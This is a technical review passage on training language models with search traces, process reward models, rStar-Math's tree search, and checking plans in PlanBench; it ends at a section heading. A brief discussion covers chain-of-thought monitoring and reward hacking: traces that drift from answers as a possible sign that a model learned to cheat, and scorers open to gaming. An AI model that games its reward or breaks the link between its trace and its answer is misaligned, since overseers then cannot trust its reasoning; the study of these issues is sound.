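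In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used Countdown, a game in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18, because 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. They wrote out 500,000 searches by 12 simple strategies, including the dead ends and backtracking. Only 57% of these searches found a solution. A 250-million-parameter model trained on them solved 51.3% of new problems, while the same model trained on 500,000 solutions without dead ends or backtracking solved 25.7%.

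Further training on the model's own successful searches added about five points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 strategies had solved. The original model's searches averaged about two arithmetic errors each, so many would fail a check of every step. A search still counted as a success if a correct solution appeared anywhere in its text.

In early 2025, Xiang and colleagues argued generally for this kind of training under the name Meta Chain-of-Thought (Meta-CoT). Textbook solutions show a finished derivation and omit the exploration that produced it. For a hard problem, a model trained on such solutions has to predict steps whose justification lies in the omitted exploration. They propose training a model on written-out searches, then improving it with reinforcement learning, so that it carries out the search in its own output.

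This argument assumes that the record helps because of its content. The two experiments from 2024 do not establish that, because the models that wrote searches differed from the others in two ways: they produced much more text before the answer, and the text was about the problem.

### A validator that replays the trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) separated the two. They used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. The models started from random weights, so everything they learned came from 500,000 mazes of 30×30 cells. One model learned only the solutions. Another learned correct A* traces followed by solutions. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces, so that each maze had its own correct solution but the trace of an unrelated maze.

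The researchers trained one set of models on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two cells. They trained another set on mazes made with Lehnert and colleagues' method, which turns 30–50% of the cells into walls at random. The tests covered both of these types, two more loop-free types (Kruskal and DFS), and "Drunkard" mazes, which are open caves that a random walk carves out of solid wall. Each test used 1,000 mazes of one type. A plan counted as correct if every move was legal and it ended at the goal, even if a shorter plan existed.

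A program checked each trace by replaying it. It read the lines in order, updated its own open and closed lists, and stopped at the first illegal operation. For the models trained on Wilson mazes, the table shows the percentage of all responses to the test mazes in which each type of error came first.

| First error | Meaning | Correct-trace model | Swapped-trace model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | A line is not a well-formed operation | 35.8 | 10.1 |
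| Not in open list | The model closes a cell it never opened | 10.2 | 59.4 |
| Trace–plan mismatch | The plan differs from the path in the trace | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Wall exploration | An operation refers to a wall | 3.0 | 30.5 |
| Goal not reached | The trace ends without closing the goal | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Already closed | The model closes the same cell twice | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Invalid neighbour | A new cell is not next to the last closed one | 0.0 | 0.0 |
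| None | The trace is valid | 42.6 | 0.0 |

The swapped-trace model always failed the check because it wrote a search of another maze, usually one with a different starting cell. A mismatch between trace and plan is a different kind of fault, because the search obeys the rules but the model's plan is not the path that the search found. In a maze with only one direct route, such a plan is almost certainly wrong.

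### Traces of the wrong maze

The next table gives each model's percentage of correct plans. For the correct-trace models, the figures in brackets are the share of those correct plans that had a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson, solutions only | Trained on Wilson, correct traces | Trained on Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on Searchformer-style, correct traces | Trained on Searchformer-style, swapped traces |
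|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| DFS | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Searchformer-style | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

On Wilson mazes, training on traces raised accuracy from 10.0% to about 80%, and the result was almost the same when the traces came from the wrong maze. Among the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, those given traces from the wrong maze did much better, with 95.4% accuracy on Drunkard mazes against 62.1% for those given the right traces. In a second training run with a different random start, the gap was smaller, at 87.8% against 66.3%.

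So a trace can help a model without containing information about the problem, for at least two possible reasons. Thousands of extra tokens give the model more computation before it answers, which it could use to find a path while writing about something else. Traces of other mazes could also teach it general facts during training, such as which coordinates are neighbours. The swapped traces provide both benefits, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots before the answer did not help, but they only prompted their models and did not train them to use the dots.

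It is less clear why models trained on correct traces should do worse. A model that imitates a real search has to keep a long record consistent, and it may never reach the answer if it makes a mistake in the record. Among the models trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the one trained on correct traces made a parsing error first in 31% of its responses, compared with 4.5% for the one trained on swapped traces.

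Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of trace in a smaller training set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell when they swapped only some of the traces and recovered when they swapped all of them. They interpret this as showing that the consistency of the training data matters more than its meaning.

These results do not show that the correct-trace models' plans are unaffected by their traces. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that trace validity is not a reliable predictor of a correct plan, because if it were, every correct plan would have a valid trace. That standard is demanding for a trace of thousands of tokens, since one error on a side branch invalidates the whole trace. On Wilson mazes, 97.7% of the correct plans still had valid traces.

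Their own counts suggest a closer link between trace and plan. Across all the test mazes, when the Wilson-trained model's trace contained an error, its plan was correct only about 3% of the time. For the model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the figure was about 10%. Part of this link is unsurprising, because a response that breaks down halfway gets both the trace and the plan wrong. But a reader could have predicted quite well whether the plan was correct from the validator's result on the trace alone.

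The validity figures are less certain because the paper may not have calculated them consistently. For the second training run on Searchformer-style mazes, it gives a trace validity of 58.9%, far below the original 81.1%. All the validity figures for that run are just below the corresponding accuracies, so they may be percentages of all plans instead of only the correct ones. In that case, the figure comparable to 81.1% would be about 91%.

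### Longer searches

A model that has learned A* should be able to run it on mazes that need a longer search than those it was trained on. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces had between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

| Length of the A* trace in tokens | Correct plans (%) | Valid traces among correct plans (%) |
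|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 72.8 | 93.2 |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8 | 87.9 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0 | 61.7 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2 | 51.8 |

Longer traces have more tokens that could be wrong, but this explains only part of the fall in validity. If the error rate per token had stayed constant, validity in the last group would have been roughly 78%, so the model evidently made more errors per token once the traces were longer than those in training. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. The data also fit a weaker conclusion, that the model learned a procedure that works within the trace lengths it has seen.

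### Reinforcement learning and the length of traces

Valmeekam and colleagues next applied GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, with 10,000 new mazes for each model. The model trained on correct traces of Searchformer-style mazes went from solving 56.2% of such mazes to solving 89.1%. Meanwhile, the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Responses with an error in the trace had a correct plan about 10% of the time before GRPO and, by the paper's counts, about 53% of the time afterwards. An error in the trace had therefore become nearly useless as a sign of a wrong plan.

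This did not happen to the Wilson-trained model, whose accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6% while trace validity stayed at 97–98%. Among the models trained on partly swapped data, validity rose from 84.9% to 91.9% when a quarter of the traces had been swapped, but fell from 30.3% to 13.2% when three quarters had been. GRPO makes the whole of a rewarded response more probable, including its trace, whether or not that trace is valid. These differences may therefore depend on how often each model already reached correct plans through invalid traces.

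The swapped-trace models benefited as well. The one trained on Wilson mazes went from 83.3% to 99.5%, with a validity of zero throughout.

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's increasingly long responses as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. In the mazes, the length of the A* trace gives an independent measure of difficulty. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson-trained model wrote longer traces for harder problems, with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the lengths, of 0.98. On Searchformer-style mazes, which it could not solve, the correlation was 0.02. The model also solved five of 100 grids in which the start and the goal lay in open space, so that almost any direct route would do. In many of the others, it wrote until it reached its 32,000-token limit.

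A long trace may therefore mean that the problem is hard or just that it is unfamiliar, and length alone is not enough to tell which.

### From small models to pretrained ones

A large language model is pretrained on a large amount of text before it learns to write traces, so it may use traces differently from a model trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* traces written out in English sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

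| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper suggests that its findings can generalise to pretrained models, since Qwen3-8B did much better after fine-tuning on swapped traces than without fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on solutions alone also brought a large improvement, and it beat swapped traces on four of the five types of maze. Models trained from scratch on swapped traces had scored more than 70 points higher on Wilson mazes than those trained on solutions alone, but this benefit disappeared in Qwen3-8B.

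Correct traces added 21 points on DFS mazes, where every correct plan came with a valid trace. They did not help on Drunkard mazes, where only a third of the correct plans had valid traces. The researchers caution that Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included maze problems, so that the model only needed to learn the answer format. That would explain why solutions alone were enough on the easier mazes, but not why correct traces worked so clearly better than swapped ones on DFS mazes.

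The results from models trained from scratch therefore show that irrelevant traces can help some models, but not that they help large ones. Even the test on Qwen3-8B differs from the case of R1, whose traces developed under reinforcement learning and do not follow a fixed algorithm.

### Whether to call it reasoning

In a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kambhampati and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue more broadly that the field should stop describing intermediate tokens as "reasoning" or "thinking". They believe these words create false confidence and lead to fruitless research. They claim only that the tokens need not have a meaning people can read, not that they never can. Their objection does not cover the messages a model sends to outside tools, which those tools must be able to process, or research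 into how the tokens help the model itself.

Kambhampati and colleagues add evidence from pretrained models. Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions broken into checkable parts, and models trained on incorrect traces did better than models trained on correct ones. This supports the claim that traces don't need to be meaningful, but it conflicts with the results for Qwen3-8B, so the effect may depend on the task. Bhambri and colleagues also found that R1's traces were the best training material for smaller models but that people rated them the least interpretable. Palod and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a model's wrong answer when they saw its trace, or a summary of the trace, than when they saw only the answer.

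The position paper considers several opposing views. One comes from studies that find human-like patterns in traces, such as reflection, repeated checking or debate among several voices, and link them to accuracy. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that these studies are often qualitative and do not show that the patterns produce the answers. A model trained on human writing would imitate human habits of expression in any case.

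Other researchers accept that the connection between trace and answer is fragile and ask developers to preserve it so that people can monitor models. Some treat a break in the connection as a sign that a model has learned to cheat. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that safety-critical work should rely on verifying the solution itself rather than on a connection that needs such protection. They would also let developers optimise the trace's tokens purely for accuracy, even if the trace no longer resembled language.

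The maze experiments support the first half of this position better than the second. They show that a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace, and that a readable trace may have nothing to do with the problem. But traces can still carry information. In the correct-trace models, the validity of the trace was a good guide to the validity of the plan until GRPO weakened the link. Verifying solutions is safer when a reliable test exists. Without one, the trace may be one of the few other sources of evidence, and training purely for accuracy could destroy it.

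Kambhampati and colleagues also cite R1 as proof that making traces readable lowers accuracy, but the later stages of R1's training recovered the lost accuracy on AIME.

### When the trace is the answer

In the maze tasks, a model could get full marks for its plan even if the rest of what it wrote was nonsense. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that rules this out. The models received facts and rules in English and had to prove a given statement. A response earned credit only if every step the proof needed was correct.

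A* can search for proofs as well as paths. The search starts from the given facts, and each application of a rule adds a new statement. The cost $g$ is the depth of the derivation so far, and $h$ estimates how much deeper it must go. Opedal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the resulting traces, each step naming the statements and the rule it used. They then applied GRPO with several different rewards. One simply gave 1 for a correct proof. Another gave a correct proof

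$$r=2^{\,1-x/x^*}$$

where $x$ is the sum of $f$ over the statements the model used and $x^*$ is the same sum for A*. A proof as efficient as the algorithm's earns 1, and one with twice the total earns one half.

Before training, the models proved almost nothing. On ProofWriter, a set of short deduction problems, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 93.5% accuracy at best, compared with 79.6% for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, which had only seen examples in its prompt. GRPO raised accuracy on this set with every reward. The plain reward for correctness gave the most correct proofs, and the other rewards gave more efficient ones.

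On DeepRD, whose problems need longer searches, fine-tuning on traces from an uninformed search ($h=0$) led to the highest accuracy. Traces from a search with a perfect heuristic led to efficient proofs but low accuracy. A model may learn more from traces that include wrong turns than from traces without any, much as Gandhi and colleagues found with Countdown.

This work shows that training can produce valid written steps when the validator checks them. It doesn't contradict the swapped-trace results, because it has no comparable control. Its main experiments compare different search orders on the right problem. Swapping the traces would also be pointless here, since a proof of a different statement is a wrong answer by definition.

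NVIDIA's account of the challenge it ran in 2026 on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, provides evidence from a less controlled setting. More than 4,000 teams trained small add-ons for the same 30-billion-parameter model, which had to infer a hidden rule in each puzzle without help from outside programs. The top two teams generated their own problems and trained on traces written by solver programs. Many strong teams also checked traces and repaired or rejected faulty ones, including some that reached the right answer through invalid steps. NVIDIA advises developers to make every step of a trace checkable, as in code or a mathematical proof.

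The success of these entries suggests that correct traces help a large pretrained model under a tight token limit, but it does not show that the entries succeeded because the traces were correct. The leading teams also compressed their traces, stored reusable patterns and tuned their training carefully, and NVIDIA reports no comparison with swapped or unchecked traces. Competitors had an incentive to drop any step that took extra work and did not help, but they would have had to try swapped traces to find out that those worked.

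## rStar-Math and tree search guided by learned step scores

Language models usually write mathematics in a mix of English and formulas. A rule-based program like the maze checker cannot check this mix, so researchers train another model to score the steps. Microsoft's rStar-Math, from January 2025, used such scores to guide a search with models of at most 7 billion parameters and reported results close to those of OpenAI's first reasoning models.

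### Step labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an influential earlier study from OpenAI, tested step scoring on MATH problems. It compared process reward models, which score each step, with outcome reward models, which learn to predict whether a finished solution has the right answer. People read solutions by a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labellers mostly saw solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly, because it must have failed to detect at least one mistake in each.

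The score of a whole solution was the probability that every step is correct, computed by multiplying the step scores. Ten steps at 0.95 each give 0.60, and thirty give 0.21, which puts long solutions at a disadvantage.

The generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and the system submitted the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. With the process scorer, the system solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than majority voting, and the process scorer's lead over both grew with the number of solutions.

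The two scorers had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, labelled by the large process scorer instead of people. Training on step labels still gave better results at every training set size. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the large process scorer reached 72.9%, the outcome scorer 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. Uesato and colleagues had found no such advantage on grade-school problems in 2022, perhaps because step labels add less when solutions are shorter.

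### Growing a tree of steps

Best-of-n scores only complete solutions. *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses step scores to guide a solution while the model is writing it. It uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), best known from programs that play Go. The question is the root of the tree, each node below it is one step, and a path from the root to an end node is a full solution.

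Each step is a sentence with Python code that carries it out. The system runs the code together with the code from all earlier steps and discards the step if the code fails to run. A step with a wrong equation can still pass if its code runs.

The search repeats four phases:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the question, the program moves from each node to its most promising child until it reaches a node that it has not yet extended.
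2. **Expansion.** The generator writes several candidates for the next step, normally eight.
3. **Rollout.** The generator continues from one of them to a final answer.
4. **Back-propagation.** The program compares the answer with the answer key and adds 1 to the total of every step on the path if it is right, or subtracts 1 if it is wrong.

"Most promising" means the highest value of

$$\text{UCT}(s)=\frac{q(s)}{N(s)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}(s)}{N(s)}}$$

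Here $q(s)$ is the running total of step $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of times the search has visited it, and $N_{\text{parent}}(s)$ is the number of visits to the node before it. The first term is the step's average result so far. The second is a bonus for steps the search has rarely tried, weighted by the constant $c$, which Guan and colleagues set to 2.

Suppose the search has visited a node ten times and can choose between two branches. Six of the seven visits to branch A ended in a right answer, as did two of the three visits to branch B.

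| Branch | Visits | Total | Average | Bonus | UCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.86 |
| B | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.33 | 1.75 | 2.09 |

The search chooses B, although A has the higher average, because three visits give little evidence about B. If this visit ends in a wrong answer, B's average drops to 0 and its UCT to 1.55, so the next visit goes to A. With $c=1$, the search would have chosen A instead of B on this visit, because A's UCT would have been 1.29 and B's 1.21.

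### Training the scorer on comparisons

After many rollouts, a step's average estimates how often the generator reaches the right answer from that step. These averages replace the human labels, but they are noisy because the default is only 16 rollouts per problem. Guan and colleagues judged them precise enough to tell good steps from bad ones but not to serve as exact targets.

They therefore trained the scorer, a "process preference model", on pairs of steps. Among candidate steps that follow the same earlier steps, they took the two with the highest averages from those that led to right answers, and the two with the lowest averages from those that led to wrong answers. The loss for each pair is $-\ln\sigma(r_+-r_-)$, where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the scores of the better and the worse step and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores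 give a loss of 0.69. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so the largest possible gap, 2, gives a loss of 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so the scorer learns which step is better without matching a particular value.

A scorer trained to reproduce the averages did almost as well. In the final system it reached 88.2% on MATH and 46.7% on AIME 2024, against 89.4% and 50.0% for the preference model. The differences amount to six problems out of 500 and one out of 30, which is weak evidence that training on pairs is better.

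The group ran four rounds of search and training on 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, it fine-tuned the original 7-billion-parameter base model on the two best solutions the search found for each problem, and trained a new scorer. From the third round on, the scorer's prediction served as the starting total $q(s)$ of each new step. Over the four rounds, the share of problems with at least one correct solution rose from 60% to 90%, and from 21% to 81% for olympiad-level problems. Part of the increase in the last round came from giving unsolved problems up to 128 rollouts. The group stopped after it inspected 20 unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19 of them.

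Guan and colleagues' claim that they did not distil a superior model is only partly true. The first-round solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a 236-billion-parameter model that scored 75.3% on MATH, compared with 58.8% for their base model. GPT-4 also wrote some of the problems.

### Better training data or better search

The next table shows the gain from training separately from the gain at solving time. For the third row, the searches produced 16 solutions per problem on AIME and AMC (an easier American contest) and 8 on the other two tests, and the scorer chose which solution to submit. All figures are percentages.

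| System | MATH | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training | 58.8 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 21.8 |
| After four rounds, one answer, no search | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| With search, 8 or 16 solutions | 89.4 | 50.0 | 87.5 | 65.3 |
| With search, 64 solutions | 90.0 | 53.3 | 87.5 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 85.5 | 44.6 | 90.0 | – |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 90.0 | 56.7 | 95.0 | 65.3 |

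On MATH, training added about 20 points and search added 11. On AIME, each contributed about half of the gain, and on AMC, search contributed more than training. The training gain depends partly on search, because search generated the training data. Fine-tuning the base model on solutions from ordinary rejection sampling gave 73.4% on MATH and 13.3% on AIME, compared with 78.4% and 26.7% using solutions from tree search.

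Improving the scorer raised accuracy more than improving the generator did. On MATH, the first-round generator scored 69.6% by itself, 75.2% with the first scorer and 87.0% with the last scorer. Replacing the first-round generator with the last one then added only 2.4 points.

These comparisons do not show how much the tree itself contributes, since the search also ends with the scorer choosing among finished solutions. Guan and colleagues compared the full system with best-of-n guided by an outcome scorer, which reached 82.6% on MATH and 26.7% on AIME. This changes both the scorer and the search. Best-of-n with the preference model would have separated their effects, but the reported ablations do not include it.

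The search takes a lot of compute. When solving a problem, the generator produces 32 candidates for every step, and one solution to an AIME problem takes 15,693 tokens on average. Going from 16 solutions to 64 therefore raises the total from about 250,000 tokens per problem to about a million, and it solved one more problem out of 30. On MATH, going from 8 solutions to 64 solved three more problems out of 500. Producing the training data took two weeks on 80 H100 GPUs in the first round, then three days on 60 A100s in each of the next two rounds and a week in the last.

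The comparison with OpenAI also used o1-preview and o1-mini, which were early or reduced versions, so it does not show that small models can rival the full o1, which reached 74% on AIME 2024 with single answers. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model overtook rStar-Math's early 2025 results within weeks, scoring 72.6%. That model is more than four times as large as rStar-Math's and learned from a much stronger teacher, but it showed that a fairly small open model could come close to o1 without any search.

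### How a search finds the scorer's mistakes

When rStar-Math generates training data, it can correct a bad step score because it checks the final answer of each rollout against the known answer. On a new problem it has no known answer to check against, and the same scorer both guides the search and picks the final solution. A solution that survived the search because one step was overrated therefore keeps that advantage in the final comparison.

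A search can do badly even with a scorer that is nearly always right, because it looks for the highest-scoring steps, and these may include the scorer's worst mistakes. Suppose half of all candidate steps are right and score 0.8, 49% are wrong and score 0.3, and the remaining 1% are wrong in a way the scorer misses and score 0.99. If the system writes $n$ candidates and keeps the top one, that step is right with probability $0.99^n-0.49^n$. This is 50% for one candidate and 93% for six, but 37% for a hundred and below 1% for five hundred. More samples can therefore lower accuracy when the system keeps the maximum, whereas with a validator that only accepts or rejects, they bring the share of right answers to a fixed level.

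Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analysed the milder case of random errors. In their model, one candidate is right and $n-1$ are wrong, the right one is better by $\Delta$, and the scorer adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The highest score among the wrong candidates then exceeds their true quality by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$, which grows with $n$. It is expected to overtake the right candidate's score once the pool is larger than

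$$\hat n=1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The limit is between two and three candidates when $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$, 8 when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$, and 91 when it is three times $\sigma$, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search. Dalal and colleagues conclude that search beyond this limit makes results worse, but their model does not quite imply that. The noise has the same distribution for all candidates, so the right one keeps its advantage and is still more likely to be chosen than any single wrong one. The choice would be worse than a random pick from the pool only if something else went wrong, such as the systematic overrating in the example above.

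### Evidence that heavier search can hurt

Dalal and colleagues used beam search, a simpler method than MCTS that keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step and permanently drops the others. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One scorer was the generator's perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it. With this scorer, widening the search from one path to four lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and left Qwen's unchanged. With Math-Shepherd, an open step scorer trained on automatic labels, the same widening raised accuracy by 6.2, 8.9 and 3.4 points respectively. Accuracy therefore fell only with the poor scorer, though the search never had more than 16 candidates to choose from.

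Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a drawback with trained scorers too. They compared beam search with independent sampling at the same number of finished solutions and measured how often at least one was right. With one solution per problem on GSM8K, search guided by step scores led by more than 20%. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5%, or by nearly 30% on the harder MATH problems. Search also used more computation, since it generated eight candidates for every path at each step. The gap was generally larger on problems harder than those the scorer had trained on.

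To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed the partial solutions many times to see which could still reach the right answer. In 77–89% of failed searches guided by a learned value model, the generator had written at least one that could at some step, but the value model ranked all of them too low to be kept.

Their measure assumes that something can recognise a right answer at the end. The 32 independent samples were the better choice with a reliable final check, but guided search was better when there was no such check and the user needed a single good answer. So the study shows that pruning loses right solutions, but not that search lowers the accuracy of the answer a user gets.

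Other results are mixed. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs a case in which beam search over $H$ steps fails at any width up to $2^{H/2-1}$, or 512 paths for 20 steps, because every path with the right first step scores worse halfway through. MCTS can recover from this kind of failure more easily because it can return to a branch it has neglected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimising an imperfect score too hard must reduce true quality, and proposes a way to find the best stopping point. By contrast, *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that on programming tasks, MCTS with a step scorer increasingly outperformed beam search, best-of-n and majority voting as the budget grew. Lightman and colleagues also saw no decline with up to 1,860 solutions, but their scorer was a version of GPT-4 trained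 on human labels for the same kind of problem.

Stroebl and colleagues add a limit that applies even if accuracy never falls. If a weak model's answers that pass the validator are right less often than a strong model's single answers, the weak model cannot match the strong model, however many times it tries. On an extended version of HumanEval, several models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. The wrong programs that passed the tests also followed naming and formatting instructions less well than the correct ones. Both results used unit tests, not step scorers, as the validator.

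### Step scorers since rStar-Math

Many step scorers do not beat majority voting. *R-PRM* (2025) compares ten scorers of 7 to 8 billion parameters on six mathematics tests, with each scorer choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Majority voting averaged 48.0%, and always choosing a correct solution when there was one would have averaged 61.4%. Eight of the ten scorers did worse than majority voting. The Qwen team's scorer, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) had reported to surpass others of its size, only matched it. Only *R-PRM*'s own scorer did better, at 49.6%.

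The later *LeanPRM* (2026) instead bases its step scores on labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Each step comes with a Lean translation, and the step counts as correct if Lean accepts it. Lean's checking is strict, but the translation reintroduces errors. In one example, a step correctly used the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it was labeled "theorem misapplication" because the Lean version named the theorem in a form that the library did not accept.

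*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026), presented in August, describes a scorer that reads the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes at each token, instead of the solution's text. A small network takes these numbers at the end of each step and ranks the finished solutions. It is trained on the generator's own attempts and whether their answers were right, so it needs no step labels. With about 2 million parameters, it matched or beat a text-based scorer with 55 million in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and test. It saves substantial computation because the generator has already computed the hidden states. However, the comparison is with another small scorer, and the method requires access to the generator's internals, which users of a closed model lack.

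*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) removes the learned scorer from the search. It uses continuations sampled from the model to estimate how likely each partial solution is, and applies an external score only to complete solutions. The paper proves that this can outperform choosing among complete solutions. The poor results with perplexity suggest that a model's own probabilities are not always a good guide in practice, though the two methods compute them differently.

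### Tree search in frontier models

R1 does not use tree search because DeepSeek abandoned the method. OpenAI has described ranking o1's answers with best-of-n, but it published too little about o1's training to tell whether tree search produced any of the training data. Guan and colleagues cite o1's system card when they describe systems in which a second model evaluates steps, but that citation is not evidence of how o1 works. These two cases also don't show whether the developers of 2026's frontier models use tree search to make training data, to answer questions, or not at all.

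### What a reader can learn from a tree

A single trace shows one line of reasoning, while a search tree also shows the steps the system considered and dropped, with the scores and visit counts used to choose between them. Because the program chose by a formula, anyone with these numbers can recompute each choice. The tree is therefore a faithful record of the search, whereas a trace may not faithfully record a model's reasoning.

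But the tree doesn't explain the two models the search relies on. A reader can see that one step scored 0.9 and another −0.2, but not what in the text made the difference. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers bring back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that checkable answers had removed, and proposes fixed checks written as code. A scorer that reads hidden states is even harder for a human to understand, because its input is also unreadable.

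Scores also mean different things in different systems. Lightman and colleagues' scorer estimates whether a step is correct. The rStar-Math scorer estimates whether the generator tends to succeed from that point, so a true but useless remark can score low, and a mistake that later steps usually repair can score high. Definitions of an incorrect step differ too. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench, a common test for step scorers, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution.

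Guan and colleagues describe one example from their search trees as "intrinsic self-reflection", in which the model recognises its own poor steps. The first three steps set up an equation that would lead to a wrong answer, and the fourth starts again with a simpler method. A simpler explanation is that one of the dozens of candidates for the fourth step may have started afresh by chance, and the scorer scored it highest. They also report that the scorer gives high scores to steps that apply a key theorem, such as Fermat's little theorem, but they support this with selected examples and do not count how often it happens.

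The most useful part of an rStar-Math solution for a reader may be the Python code, which anyone can rerun to confirm a calculation. The reader still has to judge from the text whether the code computes what the problem asked for.

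## Planning problems solved with a reasoning model and a plan checker

Planning problems can have a sound validator, unlike the written mathematics in rStar-Math. A plan is a list of actions, and a program can apply them one by one to a formal description of the world and check whether they reach the goal. Researchers can therefore measure what a reasoning model gains when such a validator checks its answers at solving time.

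### States, actions and plans

A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. A classical planning problem consists of a starting state $I$, a set of goal facts $G$, and a domain, which lists the possible actions. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\text{pre}(a)$, the facts that must be true before it can be performed. Its effects are the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $\text{del}(a)$.

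*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) is a set of planning tests for language models, built around such problems. Its best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks on a table. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty |
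| Put down x | holding x | x on the table, x clear, hand empty | holding x |
| Stack x on y | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear |
| Unstack x from y | x on y, x clear, hand empty | holding x, y clear | x on y, x clear, hand empty |

Researchers usually write these rules in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs can read directly.

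### Checking a plan by running it

If the preconditions of $a$ hold in state $s$, the next state is

$$s'=(s\setminus\text{del}(a))\cup\text{add}(a)$$

A plan checker starts from the initial state $I$ and applies the actions in order. It rejects the plan if an action's preconditions do not hold, or if some fact in the goal $G$ is false at the end. VAL, a standard planning tool, does this for plans written in PDDL. The check is sound because a valid plan is defined as one that passes both tests, so VAL can accept an invalid plan only if it has a bug.

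The checker's result doesn't depend on where a plan came from or how long it took to find. Checking takes one pass through the plan, while finding one can require searching an enormous number of states. But a valid plan can be longer than necessary. In one PlanBench example, GPT-4 needlessly unstacked a block and used six actions where four would do, and the plan still counted as a success.

### Blocksworld and its renamed version

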